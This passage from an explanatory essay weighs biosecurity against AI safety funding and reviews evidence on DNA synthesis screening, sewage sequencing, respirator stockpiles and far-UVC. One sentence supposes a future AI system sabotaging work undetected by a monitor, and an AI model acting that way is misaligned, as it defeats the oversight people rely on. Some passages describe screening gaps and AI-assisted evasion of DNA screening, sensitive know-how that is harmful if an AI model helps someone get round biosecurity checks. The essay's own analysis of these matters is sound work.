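Biosecurity estimates need adjusting as well, because the adjustment depends on the error in the final estimate of risk reduction. Suppose planners know the number of usable masks to within a factor of 1.2, but know how much risk each mask removes only to within a factor of 10. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is still about a factor of 10. If the planners knew the number of masks only to within a factor of 3, it would be about a factor of 13. Counting the masks carefully therefore makes the final estimate only slightly more reliable. Biosecurity estimates need a smaller adjustment only if people also understand the effect of masks on risk better than the effect of AI safety research on risk. The physics of filters gives some reason to think they do.

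The same adjustment applies to any claim that biosecurity is more tractable. Suppose someone initially assumes the fields are equally tractable, then estimates that biosecurity is three times as tractable, and trusts both figures about equally. Averaging them on a log scale gives the square root of three, or about 1.7, just below the break-even point of 1.8. An estimate of ten would become 3.2, well above it. So Cotra's case can still hold after Karnofsky's adjustment, but only if she has good evidence or biosecurity initially looks much more tractable.

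### Ambiguity and the wish to make a difference

People may also prefer concrete work because they dislike not knowing the odds. Daniel Ellsberg described this preference in 1961 with an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if red were more likely, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black were more likely. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Philosophers and economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, and disagree about whether it is rational.

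Karnofsky's argument doesn't require ambiguity aversion. He lowers a project's expected value because the original estimate was probably too high. Ambiguity aversion adds a further penalty after that correction, so someone who accepts both should be careful not to correct the same overestimate twice.

Ambiguity aversion also doesn't clearly favour biosecurity. Suppose a grant to AI safety would cut existential risk by between 0 and 0.4 percentage points, and a grant to biosecurity by between 0.05 and 0.1. Someone who judges each option by its worst plausible result would choose biosecurity, even though AI safety has the higher midpoint. But if the respirators might also achieve nothing, their worst results are the same, so this rule gives no reason to prefer either. And if someone worries more about the worst plausible level of AI risk than about wasting a grant, ambiguity aversion could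 make AI safety more attractive, provided the work reliably removes some share of that risk.

A related motive is the wish to make a difference personally. The philosophy paper "On the Desire to Make a Difference" (by Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and a colleague) shows that people who are risk-averse about their own contribution can collectively produce a worse result by the standards of anyone who just wants the world to be better.

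Suppose each of 1,000 donors can either save 5 lives for certain or fund a separate project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. A donor who hates achieving nothing will choose to save the 5 lives. If everyone does this, they save 5,000 lives in total. If they all fund the risky projects, they save 10,000 on average and have about a 97% chance of saving at least 5,000, although almost every donor achieves nothing.

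This reasoning works best when the projects succeed or fail independently. AI safety projects often share assumptions about what future systems will be like, so a thousand of them could all fail for the same reason. finm recommends "moderate fatalism" about such problems, which means accepting that one person probably won't decide the outcome but still thinking a small contribution to the chance of success is worth the effort.

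### Feedback and the value of information

Concrete work may also help people make better decisions later. In the earlier example, the speculative project's estimate shrank from 20 to 2.9. If a better study confirmed the 20 with an error variance of 1, the adjusted estimate would rise to 10.5 and the project would overtake its rival. A follow-up post by GiveWell explores how the final estimate depends on the error in the initial one, and *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally* concludes that research that makes estimates more accurate is valuable. On average, though, people should expect the new study to lower the estimate of 20, since they already believe it is too high.

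The information is useful only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a donor can fund either a biosecurity project that is certain to do 6 units of good or an AI project that has a 10% chance of doing 50 and otherwise does nothing. The AI project is worth 5 on average, so biosecurity is the better choice. Now suppose a trial would reveal whether the AI project works, but would use resources that could have done 1 unit of good. In one case out of ten, the donor would fund the AI project and do 50 units of good. In the other nine, the donor would fund biosecurity and do 6. The average is 10.4, or 9.4 after subtracting the unit used for the trial, which is better than choosing either project immediately.

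The trial's benefit depends heavily on its accuracy. If half of the useless AI projects would also pass, the average drops to 7.7, or 6.7 after costs. Running the trial is then only 0.7 units better than choosing biosecurity straight away, compared with 3.4 units better when the trial was perfect.

Measurable outputs can make an uncertain project worth trying only if they reveal something about the uncertain part. Counting the planted flaws that a monitor catches may not show whether it would catch a future system's sabotage, just as perfecting a respirator's seal won't show whether workers would leave home in a pandemic.

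## Evidence on DNA synthesis screening and metagenomic surveillance

Outsiders can test DNA synthesis screening directly by ordering a suspicious sequence and seeing whether the company ships it. Metagenomic surveillance allows a weaker test, since laboratories can measure how well they find known viruses in sewage but not how well they would find an engineered one. Even when either method tests well, it is much harder to say how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

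### How a company screens an order

A customer sends a DNA provider the sequence they want, along with their name and institution. Software then compares the sequence with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A 2024 US framework required the software to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the individual letters of the code), according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

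A match doesn't mean the customer is dangerous, because harmless organisms share genes with harmful ones and vaccine developers need real pathogen sequences. Gammack, an executive at a DNA provider, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that staff follow up a match by investigating the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

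Screening the ordered sequences costs little. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, notes that free tools can screen thousands of nucleotides a second. Checking customers costs more because someone has to look up their publications, confirm where they work and consult sanctions lists. The guide cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70–210, so for a customer who orders only once, the human check adds 7–20% to the cost and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. The difference matters because companies that screen compete with companies that don't.

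Providers also need to agree on which sequences count as dangerous. No government had issued a sufficiently detailed standard by June 2026, and companies were using different databases. A voluntary consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and regulators could adopt its classification as a starting point.

### What tests of screening have found

Companies began to organise after a *Guardian* reporter managed to order a piece of smallpox DNA in 2006. Three years later, five large providers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and wrote a common screening protocol, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

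Auditors have since found that voluntary screening leaves large gaps. IFP cites a 2025 study suggesting that many providers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other researchers disputed its methods, but according to the guide, several unpublished studies, including one its authors helped run, support the general conclusion. Some companies that claimed to screen did it badly. The unpublished studies are kept private to prevent attackers from learning from them, so outsiders have to trust people who fund screening tools and are recruiting for the work. Still, the companies have little reason to exaggerate the problem, and Gammack also calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system".

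A second kind of test examines only the screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025) tested whether AI could disguise dangerous proteins. The researchers used open-source AI to design over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and gave them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands got through, and some of the systems could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences.

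The developers then updated their software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the updated tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that were more likely, based on computer modeling, to work like the original protein.

That average is encouraging, but it could understate or overstate the risk. An attacker faces one company's software, which may be worse than average, and the figure leaves out variants that seemed less likely to work. On the other hand, some of the missed variants may have been harmless. Researchers made a few similarly redesigned versions of benign proteins, which did not reliably keep their function. The screening tests also covered only individual proteins, and causing a pandemic takes much more than one working protein.

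The 97% also applies to design tools from around 2023. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (November 2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents might already have made many screening protocols inadequate unless updated. They added that, because of new ways of assembling DNA, screening only gene-length orders was no longer enough. The three work at Sentinel Bio and remain optimistic about fixing both problems, but said they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less robust.

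Snyder-Beattie argued in his four pillars post that defenders should win this kind of contest in the long run, because recognising something dangerous ought to be easier than designing it. The *Science* study gives this argument some support, since the developers fixed much of the problem during the project. But the people who found the problem helped them, whereas a real attacker wouldn't disclose a weakness, and developers might not learn of it until someone had used it.

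### How many companies have to screen

Sentinel Bio's staff want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and attackers to be unable to tell which companies screen.

The last condition matters because an attacker who knows which companies don't screen can simply use one of them. With Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity expert, the staff modelled an attacker who may or may not manage to identify such a company. The attacker chooses a provider, may be refused, and may try again unless the police intervene or the attacker gives up. A simplified version, in which the attacker can never tell which companies screen and has to choose at random, gives:

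chance of obtaining the DNA = s / [s + (1 − s) × r]

Here s is the chance that a single order succeeds, and r is the chance that a refusal stops the attacker permanently. The table uses invented values of r and assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders at companies that use it.

| Companies that screen | Attacker succeeds if half of refusals end the attempt | Attacker succeeds if a tenth do |
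|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

The first few companies to adopt screening barely inconvenience the attacker. In the full model, too, screening has little benefit until about half of companies do it, after which the benefit grows rapidly. The right-hand column also shows the importance of reporting suspicious customers. If companies only turn them away, most attackers can keep trying until they succeed.

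It is unclear how close the industry is to screening 80% of orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium hold an estimated 80% of the world market, and ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) similarly reports that about 20% of orders go unscreened. But Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers had screening outsiders could identify.

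These findings are compatible because a few companies make most of the DNA. If only 20 of 200 companies screened, and those 20 filled 80% of all orders, then 10% of companies would be screening 80% of orders. The 10% matters more when modeling an attacker who can choose among companies. The true share of companies that screen is probably higher than the public record suggests, since some may screen without advertising it. Publishing a better count could help attackers if it named the companies, so the people running this project have a good reason to keep part of their evidence secret. That makes screening less concrete than it looks, since outsiders can't check the coverage.

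### The law in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on DNA synthesis screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

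The new DNA synthesis screening policy replaces the 2024 framework, which let suppliers vouch for their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test both the software and the suppliers, and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. However, NIST's work depends on funding that Congress may not provide, and a later president could rewrite the policy.

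The larger gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to follow it. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirement. The Senate version, which Tom Cotton introduced in January, would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

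Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom legally required DNA synthesis screening when IFP published its guide in June 2026. The EU's proposed Biotech Act, which would mostly loosen regulation, includes screening as a security measure. The British government has called mandatory screening a priority, but its 2024 guidance is voluntary. New Zealand has introduced a bill on screening.

About 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11% in the EU and 33% in China. Even if all three required screening and every company complied, coverage would be 69%, short of the 80% target. Reaching the target would also require laws in other countries or companies that choose to screen.

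*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American purchasing rules may lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep access to the US market. Sentinel Bio's staff know of a German provider that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

### How much risk screening could remove

Experts broadly agree that more companies should screen DNA orders. Researchers, technology executives and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) supporting a legal screening requirement, and major US suppliers have endorsed legislation. Such strong agreement is unusual for a project aimed at catastrophic risk. But in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins that people can modify dangerous organisms without synthesising their DNA from scratch.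 She considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

In a cost-benefit study, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, with a net benefit of £150 million a year. Those figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. Richard Moulange, who works at the Centre, told Wiblin that the benefits would exceed the costs even if no other country adopted screening. But the benefits come from preventing pandemics, so the result depends on an estimate of how many pandemics screening would prevent, which no audit can provide.

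The same difficulty appears in any estimate of existential risk. Suppose 40% of the risk from biology comes from people who would have to order DNA, and wider screening raises coverage from 20% to 80%. In the more favourable column of the table, these people's chance of success falls by about half. If half of those stopped by screening find another route, screening removes about 10% of the biological risk. That would cut a 2% risk by 0.2 percentage points, a fifth of the reduction from halving the risk. But if only 10% of the risk comes from such people, perhaps because states with their own laboratories are the main danger, the reduction falls to 0.05 points.

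Audits can improve the estimate of how often screening works, and market surveys can improve the estimate of its coverage. Neither can show who might try to cause a pandemic or what they would do if their order were refused, and in this example that uncertainty changes the answer by a factor of four.

One more person working in this field might still achieve a lot. Staff at Sentinel Bio know of fewer than 50 people working full-time on the security of synthetic DNA, and of nobody working full-time on securing the benchtop machines that print it. They think the field needs five times as many people. They also warn newcomers against choosing AI-assisted evasion of screening, the most interesting technical problem, when many companies don't screen at all. They think persuading governments to require screening comes first.

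### From a sewage sample to an alert

Metagenomic surveillance begins with a sample, often from a sewage treatment plant. Technicians concentrate the viruses, extract the genetic material and put it through a sequencing machine, which reads millions or billions of short fragments. Most of these fragments come from bacteria and other organisms that nobody is looking for.

Software sorts the fragments and checks them for possible threats. Fragments that match a known pathogen are fairly easy to identify. To find an engineered virus, the software can look for fragments in which part of a known virus is joined to a sequence that doesn't belong there. To find a pathogen unlike any in the databases, it can look for sequences that keep becoming more common. Analysts then check the result, ideally by designing a specific test and running it on new samples, before they alert public health officials.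 Moulange considers sewage sequencing critical because an engineered threat may not resemble anything in a database.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio, has tried to estimate how much sequencing this would take. Its researchers combined data from four earlier sewage studies with estimates of how many local people had various viruses. They estimated that if 1% of people caught SARS-CoV-2 in a week, the virus would supply between 0.0038 and 2.4 of every 10 million sequenced fragments, depending on the study. Differences in laboratory methods and in how sewage flows through each system probably explain much of this more than 600-fold range.

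Cost varies enormously across this range. The detection target in the four pillars plan is an alert when about 0.1% of people have caught the disease. If infections double every three days, about 0.08% of people would have caught it in the week before that alert. If the pathogen also sheds like SARS-CoV-2, a billion fragments would contain about 19 from the virus under the best study's conditions and 0.03 under the worst study's.

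If analysts need 100 viral fragments to be confident, and sequencing a billion fragments costs $1,000, a sample would cost about $5,000 in the best case and $3.3 million in the worst. Taking one sample a week from each of 30 sites would then cost $8 million a year in the best case and $5 billion in the worst. Snyder-Beattie estimates that an initial detection programme would cost less than about $100 million a year, which is reasonable if laboratories can reproduce the better results but far too low if they can't.

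Laboratories can enrich a sample with molecular bait that pulls out the viruses they want. The Observatory estimated that this would cut the cost of detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 more than twentyfold. But the bait works on viruses chosen in advance, so a laboratory that relies on it may become worse at finding an unexpected one.

The Observatory's pilots show that its methods can detect engineered genetic material in real sewage. In 2024 its software flagged pieces of modified HIV that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. These weren't a threat, so they were a useful test of the software, and they show that unusual genetic material can have an innocent source.

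False alarms could become a serious problem. Thirty sites sampled weekly produce 1,560 results a year. If one in a thousand wrongly suggests a new pathogen, officials will receive about 1.6 false alarms a year. If engineered pandemics occur once a century, that is roughly 156 false alarms for each real one. Repeating the test would eliminate most false alarms but would take time.

Sampling people directly avoids some of these problems, because a swab from an infected person contains far more of the virus than sewage does. The detection centre that Snyder-Beattie and Alley proposed would have tested perhaps 100 travellers a day. If the tests were perfect and travellers were as likely to be infected as everyone else, the centre would have about a 38% chance of finding at least one case by the time 0.1% of people had caught the disease. It would need to test about 620 travellers a day for a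 95% chance. A slow-spreading pathogen would be easier to detect, since the centre would have more days to find it at each stage.

### What an alert would buy

If 0.1% of people have caught a disease, it takes about nine more doublings for half the population to catch it. At three days each, that is 27 days. It would really take slightly longer, perhaps 30 days, because the disease spreads more slowly as fewer uninfected people remain.

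If a laboratory takes a week to collect, sequence and interpret a sample, infections grow fivefold in the meantime. To raise the alarm when 0.1% of people have been infected, it has to find the pathogen in a sample taken when only 0.02% had been, which requires about five times as much sequencing.

Sequencing is most useful against a pathogen that spreads for weeks before it makes people seriously ill. If a quick and deadly infection reached 0.1% of Americans, or 340,000 people, hospitals would have noticed long before. But if severe symptoms took 30 days to appear, only about 330 people would be severely ill when 340,000 had caught the disease, and doctors in different cities might not connect their cases. If doctors needed to see 10,000 severe cases before recognising the danger, a sequencing alert at 0.1% would come about 15 days earlier. By the time doctors noticed, 3% of the country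 would have caught the disease.

Governments would have to act within those days. They had much clearer evidence in 2020. Chinese scientists had published the genome of the COVID virus by 11 January, and patients were already dying, yet the World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until 11 March, 60 days later. That is more than twice the time the detection target would provide. Many governments waited until March to impose lockdowns.

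Officials might move faster if they thought a disease would kill most people who caught it. But more effective surveillance would leave them with less other evidence when an alert arrived. An alert from sewage might come before anyone was known to be ill, and officials would have to shut down much of the economy because of a pattern in sequencing data.

IFP's guide predicts that the response to an attack in the near future would look much like the response to COVID-19, with lockdowns while people waited for vaccines. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate vaccine coverage. In 27 days, governments could use only what they already had, such as travel restrictions, school closures and any respirators in stock.

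How soon governments act matters a great deal. Suppose restrictions slowed the spread so that infections doubled every six days instead of every three. If governments imposed them a week after the alert, half the population would have caught the disease about 40 days after that instead of 20, a gain of 20 days. If they waited three weeks, about 13% of people would already have caught it, and the same restrictions would gain only 6 days. Finding the pathogen a week earlier would therefore achieve little if officials then took two extra weeks to decide what to do.

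Governments could shorten that delay by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would trigger which measures and who could order them. This would take the same kind of political work as getting a screening law through Congress.

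## Evidence on respirator stockpiles and far-UVC light

Respirators can be stored for years until they are needed, but far-UVC lamps must be installed before the pathogen arrives. Engineers can measure how well respirators filter particles and how well far-UVC light kills microbes. Researchers know much less about how many infections either one prevents, even in an ordinary winter.

### Protection factors and prices

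A mask's protection factor is the ratio of particles outside it to particles inside it, so a mask with a factor of 100 lets in one particle in a hundred. Some masks also filter the air their wearers breathe out. If an infected person and a colleague both wear one with a factor of 100 in each direction, the first mask releases a hundredth of the infected person's particles and the second lets in a hundredth of those, for a combined factor of 10,000. A mask with a valve that releases unfiltered breath doesn't give this double protection.

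Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that a factor of 10,000 would stop even measles, because a person can breathe out only a limited number of particles. In his written plan, he says just that it might be enough in the worst case.

Both figures assume that people keep their masks on. Suppose two colleagues wear masks with a factor of 100 for 95% of a shift and take them off together to eat. If their exposure is otherwise constant, their combined factor falls from 10,000 to about 20. Better masks would hardly help, because nearly all the exposure happens during the meal. If they ate at different times, so that one of them was always wearing a mask, the factor would be about 900.

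Snyder-Beattie's plan compares five kinds of equipment:

| Equipment | Price | Daily cost per person over six months | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5–10 cents | 5–10 cents | Under 10 |
| N95 (disposable) | 50 cents to $1 | 25–50 cents | 10–100 |
| Elastomeric half-face respirator | $20–80 | 10–50 cents | 100 to over 1,000 |
| Powered respirator, with a fan that blows in filtered air | $600–2,500 | $5–15 | About 10,000 |
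| Sealed suit with its own air supply | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 | About 1 million |

Powered respirators protect much better than elastomerics, but 30 million of them would cost at least $18 billion. The table implies that each N95 lasts two days, so a six-month supply costs $45–90, compared with $20–80 for an elastomeric. That saving is smaller than Wiblin suggested in the interview, where he said elastomerics might cost a hundredth as much as N95s.

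If the price of an elastomeric fell to $10, the N95s would cost roughly five to nine times as much. Snyder-Beattie expects the mask he showed Wiblin to last 20 years on a shelf, although he would like more tests and his written plan claims only "more than 10 years". A government that had to replace its N95s every five years would spend 18 to 36 times as much over two decades as one that bought $10 elastomerics that lasted 20 years.

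The plan's two American budgets also assume different prices. One is $2 billion for 40 million respirators at $50 each, which the plan compares favourably with the price of a single B-2 bomber. The other, in the victory condition, is less than $500 million for 30 million respirators. That is under $17 each, below the $20–80 range in the plan's own table.

The cheaper version is plausible, since some overseas manufacturers claim to make elastomeric respirators for under $5 and Snyder-Beattie is "reasonably confident" of reaching $10. He would replace medical-grade silicone with food-grade silicone and perhaps use one filter instead of two. At $10 each, 30 million masks would cost $300 million, leaving $200 million of the $500 million budget for storage and delivery. The budget would just about cover masks for 45 million workers, the highest estimate he cites. At $20 each, it wouldn't cover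 30 million masks.

Wiblin guessed $10 billion for the whole world, based on a billion essential workers at $10 each. Blueprint Biosecurity's researchers estimated $50 billion, five times as much, so the price of the mask may not be the main uncertainty.

### Masks at work

A mask's protection factor can be much higher in a laboratory than on someone who is talking, sweating and lifting things. To allow for this, American workplace regulators require a worker to score at least 100 on a quantitative fit test to use a half-face respirator, but assume a factor of only 10 at work. This rating is the same for N95s and elastomeric half-masks.

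The figure of 10 is deliberately cautious, and most trained workers should get more protection. But Snyder-Beattie's victory condition uses the fit-test score of 100, so a stockpile could meet the condition while some users got far less protection. Two masks that each achieved a factor of 10 in both directions would give a combined factor of 100.

Training and fit testing are supposed to prevent such leaks, but an emergency would leave little time for either. Snyder-Beattie said the respirator he showed Wiblin would fit 90% of faces at the first attempt. If so, about 3 million of 30 million workers would still need help or a different mask. A beard like Wiblin's would also break the seal. CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* advises employers to check which models their staff have been fit tested for before buying any. A programme that sends everyone the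 same unfamiliar model can't follow that advice unless workers try it on beforehand.

Randomised trials of masks have produced modest or null results. In "N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza Among Health Care Personnel" (2019), Lewis Radonovich and colleagues compared N95s with medical masks among staff at American outpatient clinics. Staff in the N95 group had laboratory-confirmed flu in 8.2% of the seasons they took part in, compared with 7.2% in the medical mask group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But staff only had to wear their masks near patients with respiratory illness, so they could still catch flu from colleagues or at home.

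"Impact of community masking on COVID-19" (Abaluck et al., 2021) reports a trial of masks in 600 villages in Bangladesh. In the villages that received them, free masks and active promotion raised proper mask-wearing from about 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%.

Neither trial tested elastomeric respirators or people who believed that infection would kill them. But the trials do show that an imperfectly worn mask can protect its wearer much less than its filter could. Snyder-Beattie reasonably replies that COVID killed many people but was not deadly enough to make everyone take extreme precautions. SARS killed a much larger share of the people it infected, and he thinks the greater fear helped countries such as South Korea contain it.

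### What happened to the American stockpile

The United States had a national stockpile of N95s in 2020, but its main problem was that it held too few for essential workers. In early March, the US health department said it had about 1% of the respirators that health workers would need in a full-blown pandemic. Some masks, particularly in private stockpiles, had also expired or had broken elastic. Snyder-Beattie first told 80,000 Hours that the masks in the national stockpile had these defects, then added a correction.

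Nicole McCullough of the manufacturer 3M described the same shortage at a National Academies workshop. Many hospitals and industrial companies had not stocked protective equipment, so they all tried to buy it at once. Some of the national stockpile was also past its shelf life. Elastomeric respirators would help with both problems, because one mask replaces dozens of N95s and lasts longer in storage. Someone still has to buy enough of them and keep checking them between pandemics.

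The government has since bought some. In September 2021 the manufacturer Dentec Safety announced that it had won part of a federal contract for elastomerics without exhalation valves, which filter air in both directions (*US Government Award For Comfort-AirNxMD® Reusable Half Mask Respirator*, 2021). A federal agency also paid for research on the mask Snyder-Beattie demonstrated. But when the Biden administration distributed N95s from the national stockpile to the public, the trade association ISEA called for the stockpile to be refilled quickly (*Mask makers support Biden's N95 plan*). ISEA's members sell the masks, though a state facing a new emergency would also need them.

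In a separate philanthropic effort, Bakerlee wrote in 2026 that his team was funding ProEquip, an organisation working towards a respirator stockpile and delivery system for essential workers in the United States. Snyder-Beattie imagines workers waking up to find a respirator on the doorstep. He doesn't consider this a hard technical problem, and Wiblin pointed out that most American and British homes already get a delivery every day. But the organisers would need a current list of tens of millions of workers, and the delivery drivers would need masks first.

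### How far-UVC cleans a room

*Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* argues for defences that don't depend on people remembering to use them. Its author, who has worked on far-UVC and admits to a possible bias towards it, thinks people are too lazy and careless for masks to be a reliable defence. Far-UVC lamps or air filters could, in theory, stop an outbreak before anyone noticed it.

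Ultraviolet light in the UVC range damages the DNA, RNA and proteins that microbes need to infect people or reproduce. Conventional germicidal lamps emit light at about 254 nanometres, which can burn skin and temporarily injure eyes, so engineers usually enclose them or aim them above people's heads. Many far-UVC lamps emit at 222 nanometres. Proteins absorb this light so strongly that most of it stops in the dead outer layer of the skin. A virus or bacterium is much thinner than that layer, so the light can still reach its genetic material. Far-UVC lamps can therefore treat the air people are breathing.

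Researchers describe the effect in equivalent air changes per hour, the amount of clean air that would lower the concentration of live microbes just as much. If a room has V real air changes an hour, the lamps add U equivalent ones, and the air mixes well, then:

share of live microbes remaining = V / (V + U)

Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, where the lamps cut live airborne bacteria by 98.4%. That was equivalent to 184 air changes an hour. The CDC recommends at least five in workplaces, and American operating theatres need 20. Together, the 98.4% and 184 figures imply that the chamber's own ventilation provided about three air changes an hour. In a room that already had 20, the same lamps would cut the bacteria by about 90%, because ventilation would already have removed many of them.

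Results vary widely with the microbe and the conditions. In one study, far-UVC light inactivated a virus in an occupied room at a rate equivalent to 1,480 air changes an hour, with an average intensity of 0.82 microwatts per square centimetre. The bacterial tests reached the equivalent of 184 air changes an hour, with intensities of up to 2.7 microwatts per square centimetre. Physics World's *Far-UVC light zaps airborne pathogens in realistic conditions* reports that the team behind the 2022 chamber experiment still wanted to test the lamps in real buildings and hoped to study how well the light works over short distances.

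Distance matters because the light needs time to work. At 184 equivalent air changes per hour, half of the live bacteria remain after about 14 seconds. If a cough takes two seconds to reach someone's face, the light inactivates about 10% of the bacteria on the way, or about 56% at 1,480 air changes per hour. Far-UVC should therefore protect people across a room better than two people talking face to face, who could still benefit from masks.

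### Safety and ozone

The evidence so far suggests that far-UVC is safe within current exposure limits. *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies* supports using it within existing guidelines but calls for trials of higher doses over longer periods. Nobody knows the highest safe dose. Knowing it would matter most early in a pandemic, when people might want brighter lamps. One care-home trial used a limit of 23 millijoules per square centimetre per day, which allows an average of about 0.8 microwatts per square centimetre over eight hours.

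*Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* describes a review of skin and eye safety and a plan for the safety and effectiveness studies still needed. Some lamps also emit small amounts of more harmful wavelengths, so they may need filters. *Far UV-C Radiation*, from the IUVA, an association that promotes ultraviolet technology, reports no evidence of harm to human skin or eyes at germicidal doses, but advises designers to measure ozone.

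Far-UVC light can produce ozone from oxygen in the air, and the ozone can react with chemicals from sources such as cleaning products. Ventilation removes both, so ozone may be worst in the badly ventilated rooms where the lamps would help most against infection. In early measurements at care homes, Danish researchers found ozone levels too low for their instrument to detect. They expanded their monitoring anyway, because earlier studies had mostly used small, empty spaces.

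### Trials in care homes

Care homes are a good place to test germicidal light because residents are vulnerable and spend most of their time indoors. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, ran a randomised trial of conventional ultraviolet appliances in four Australian homes. They divided each home into two zones and alternated which zone had the appliances on. Each six-week period ended with a two-week gap, and the trial lasted just over two years. The appliances cleaned shared areas such as dining rooms and corridors, but not bedrooms.

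The trial found no statistically significant effect on respiratory infections, the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. They counted 248 infections with the appliances off and 227 with them on, a difference of 21. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 22. After adjustment, the infection rate was 9% lower with the appliances on, but the result was compatible with anything from 23% fewer infections to 9% more.

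In an analysis the researchers added later, infections accumulated 12.2% more slowly with the appliances on, a statistically significant difference. That is weaker evidence. Each week's running total includes all earlier infections, so successive weeks aren't independent, though they tried to correct for this. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026), in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, nevertheless presented the trial to other doctors as showing a significant reduction in cumulative infections.

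The appliances may have prevented some infections despite the null result. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, but appliances in shared areas were unlikely to achieve that if residents caught many of their infections elsewhere. If residents caught a fifth of their infections in shared areas and the appliances prevented half of these, total infections would fall by 10%. A trial would need to record about 2,800 infections to detect that reduction reliably, nearly six times as many as this one did, and more if infections occurred in clusters.

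The Danish trial tested far-UVC itself and produced a much more dramatic result. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, followed 635 residents of 12 homes for six months. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in common rooms and bedrooms. The researchers counted infections treated in hospital, including urinary and bloodstream infections as well as respiratory ones.

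| Lamps | Homes | Infections per 10,000 resident-days | Rate compared with usual care, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 86.2 | 1 |
| Common rooms | 1 | 10.4 | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) |
| Common rooms and bedrooms | 1 | 59.1 | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |

An 88% reduction would be extraordinary. The home with lamps in more rooms did much worse, which Kristensen and colleagues took as a sign of bias or chance. They did not assign the homes at random, and each lamp group had only one home, so the study can't separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the homes. For example, staff cleaned the common rooms daily in the most successful home but weekly in the other home with lamps. Lamps also can't prevent the many infections caused by microbes already in a resident's body. The researchers call the results preliminary, and their affiliations include UV Medico, which made the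 lamps.

Better trials could settle more of this. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of far-UVC in Canadian care homes, with placebo lamps so that neither residents nor staff would know which homes had the real ones. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry of the same title lists the trial as completed. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for another randomised trial, in French nursing homes, in which each group of residents will spend time with and without the devices.

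### What Blueprint Biosecurity wants to establish

Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that promotes far-UVC, agrees that strong real-world evidence is missing. It spent nearly two years reviewing research and interviewing hundreds of experts for a report on what to do next. In the *Works in Progress* article, a Blueprint Biosecurity staff member compares the proposed research programme to drug development. Researchers would first work out what dose real rooms need and check for biological and chemical side effects, then run large trials that randomly assign whole buildings or institutions to have the lamps.

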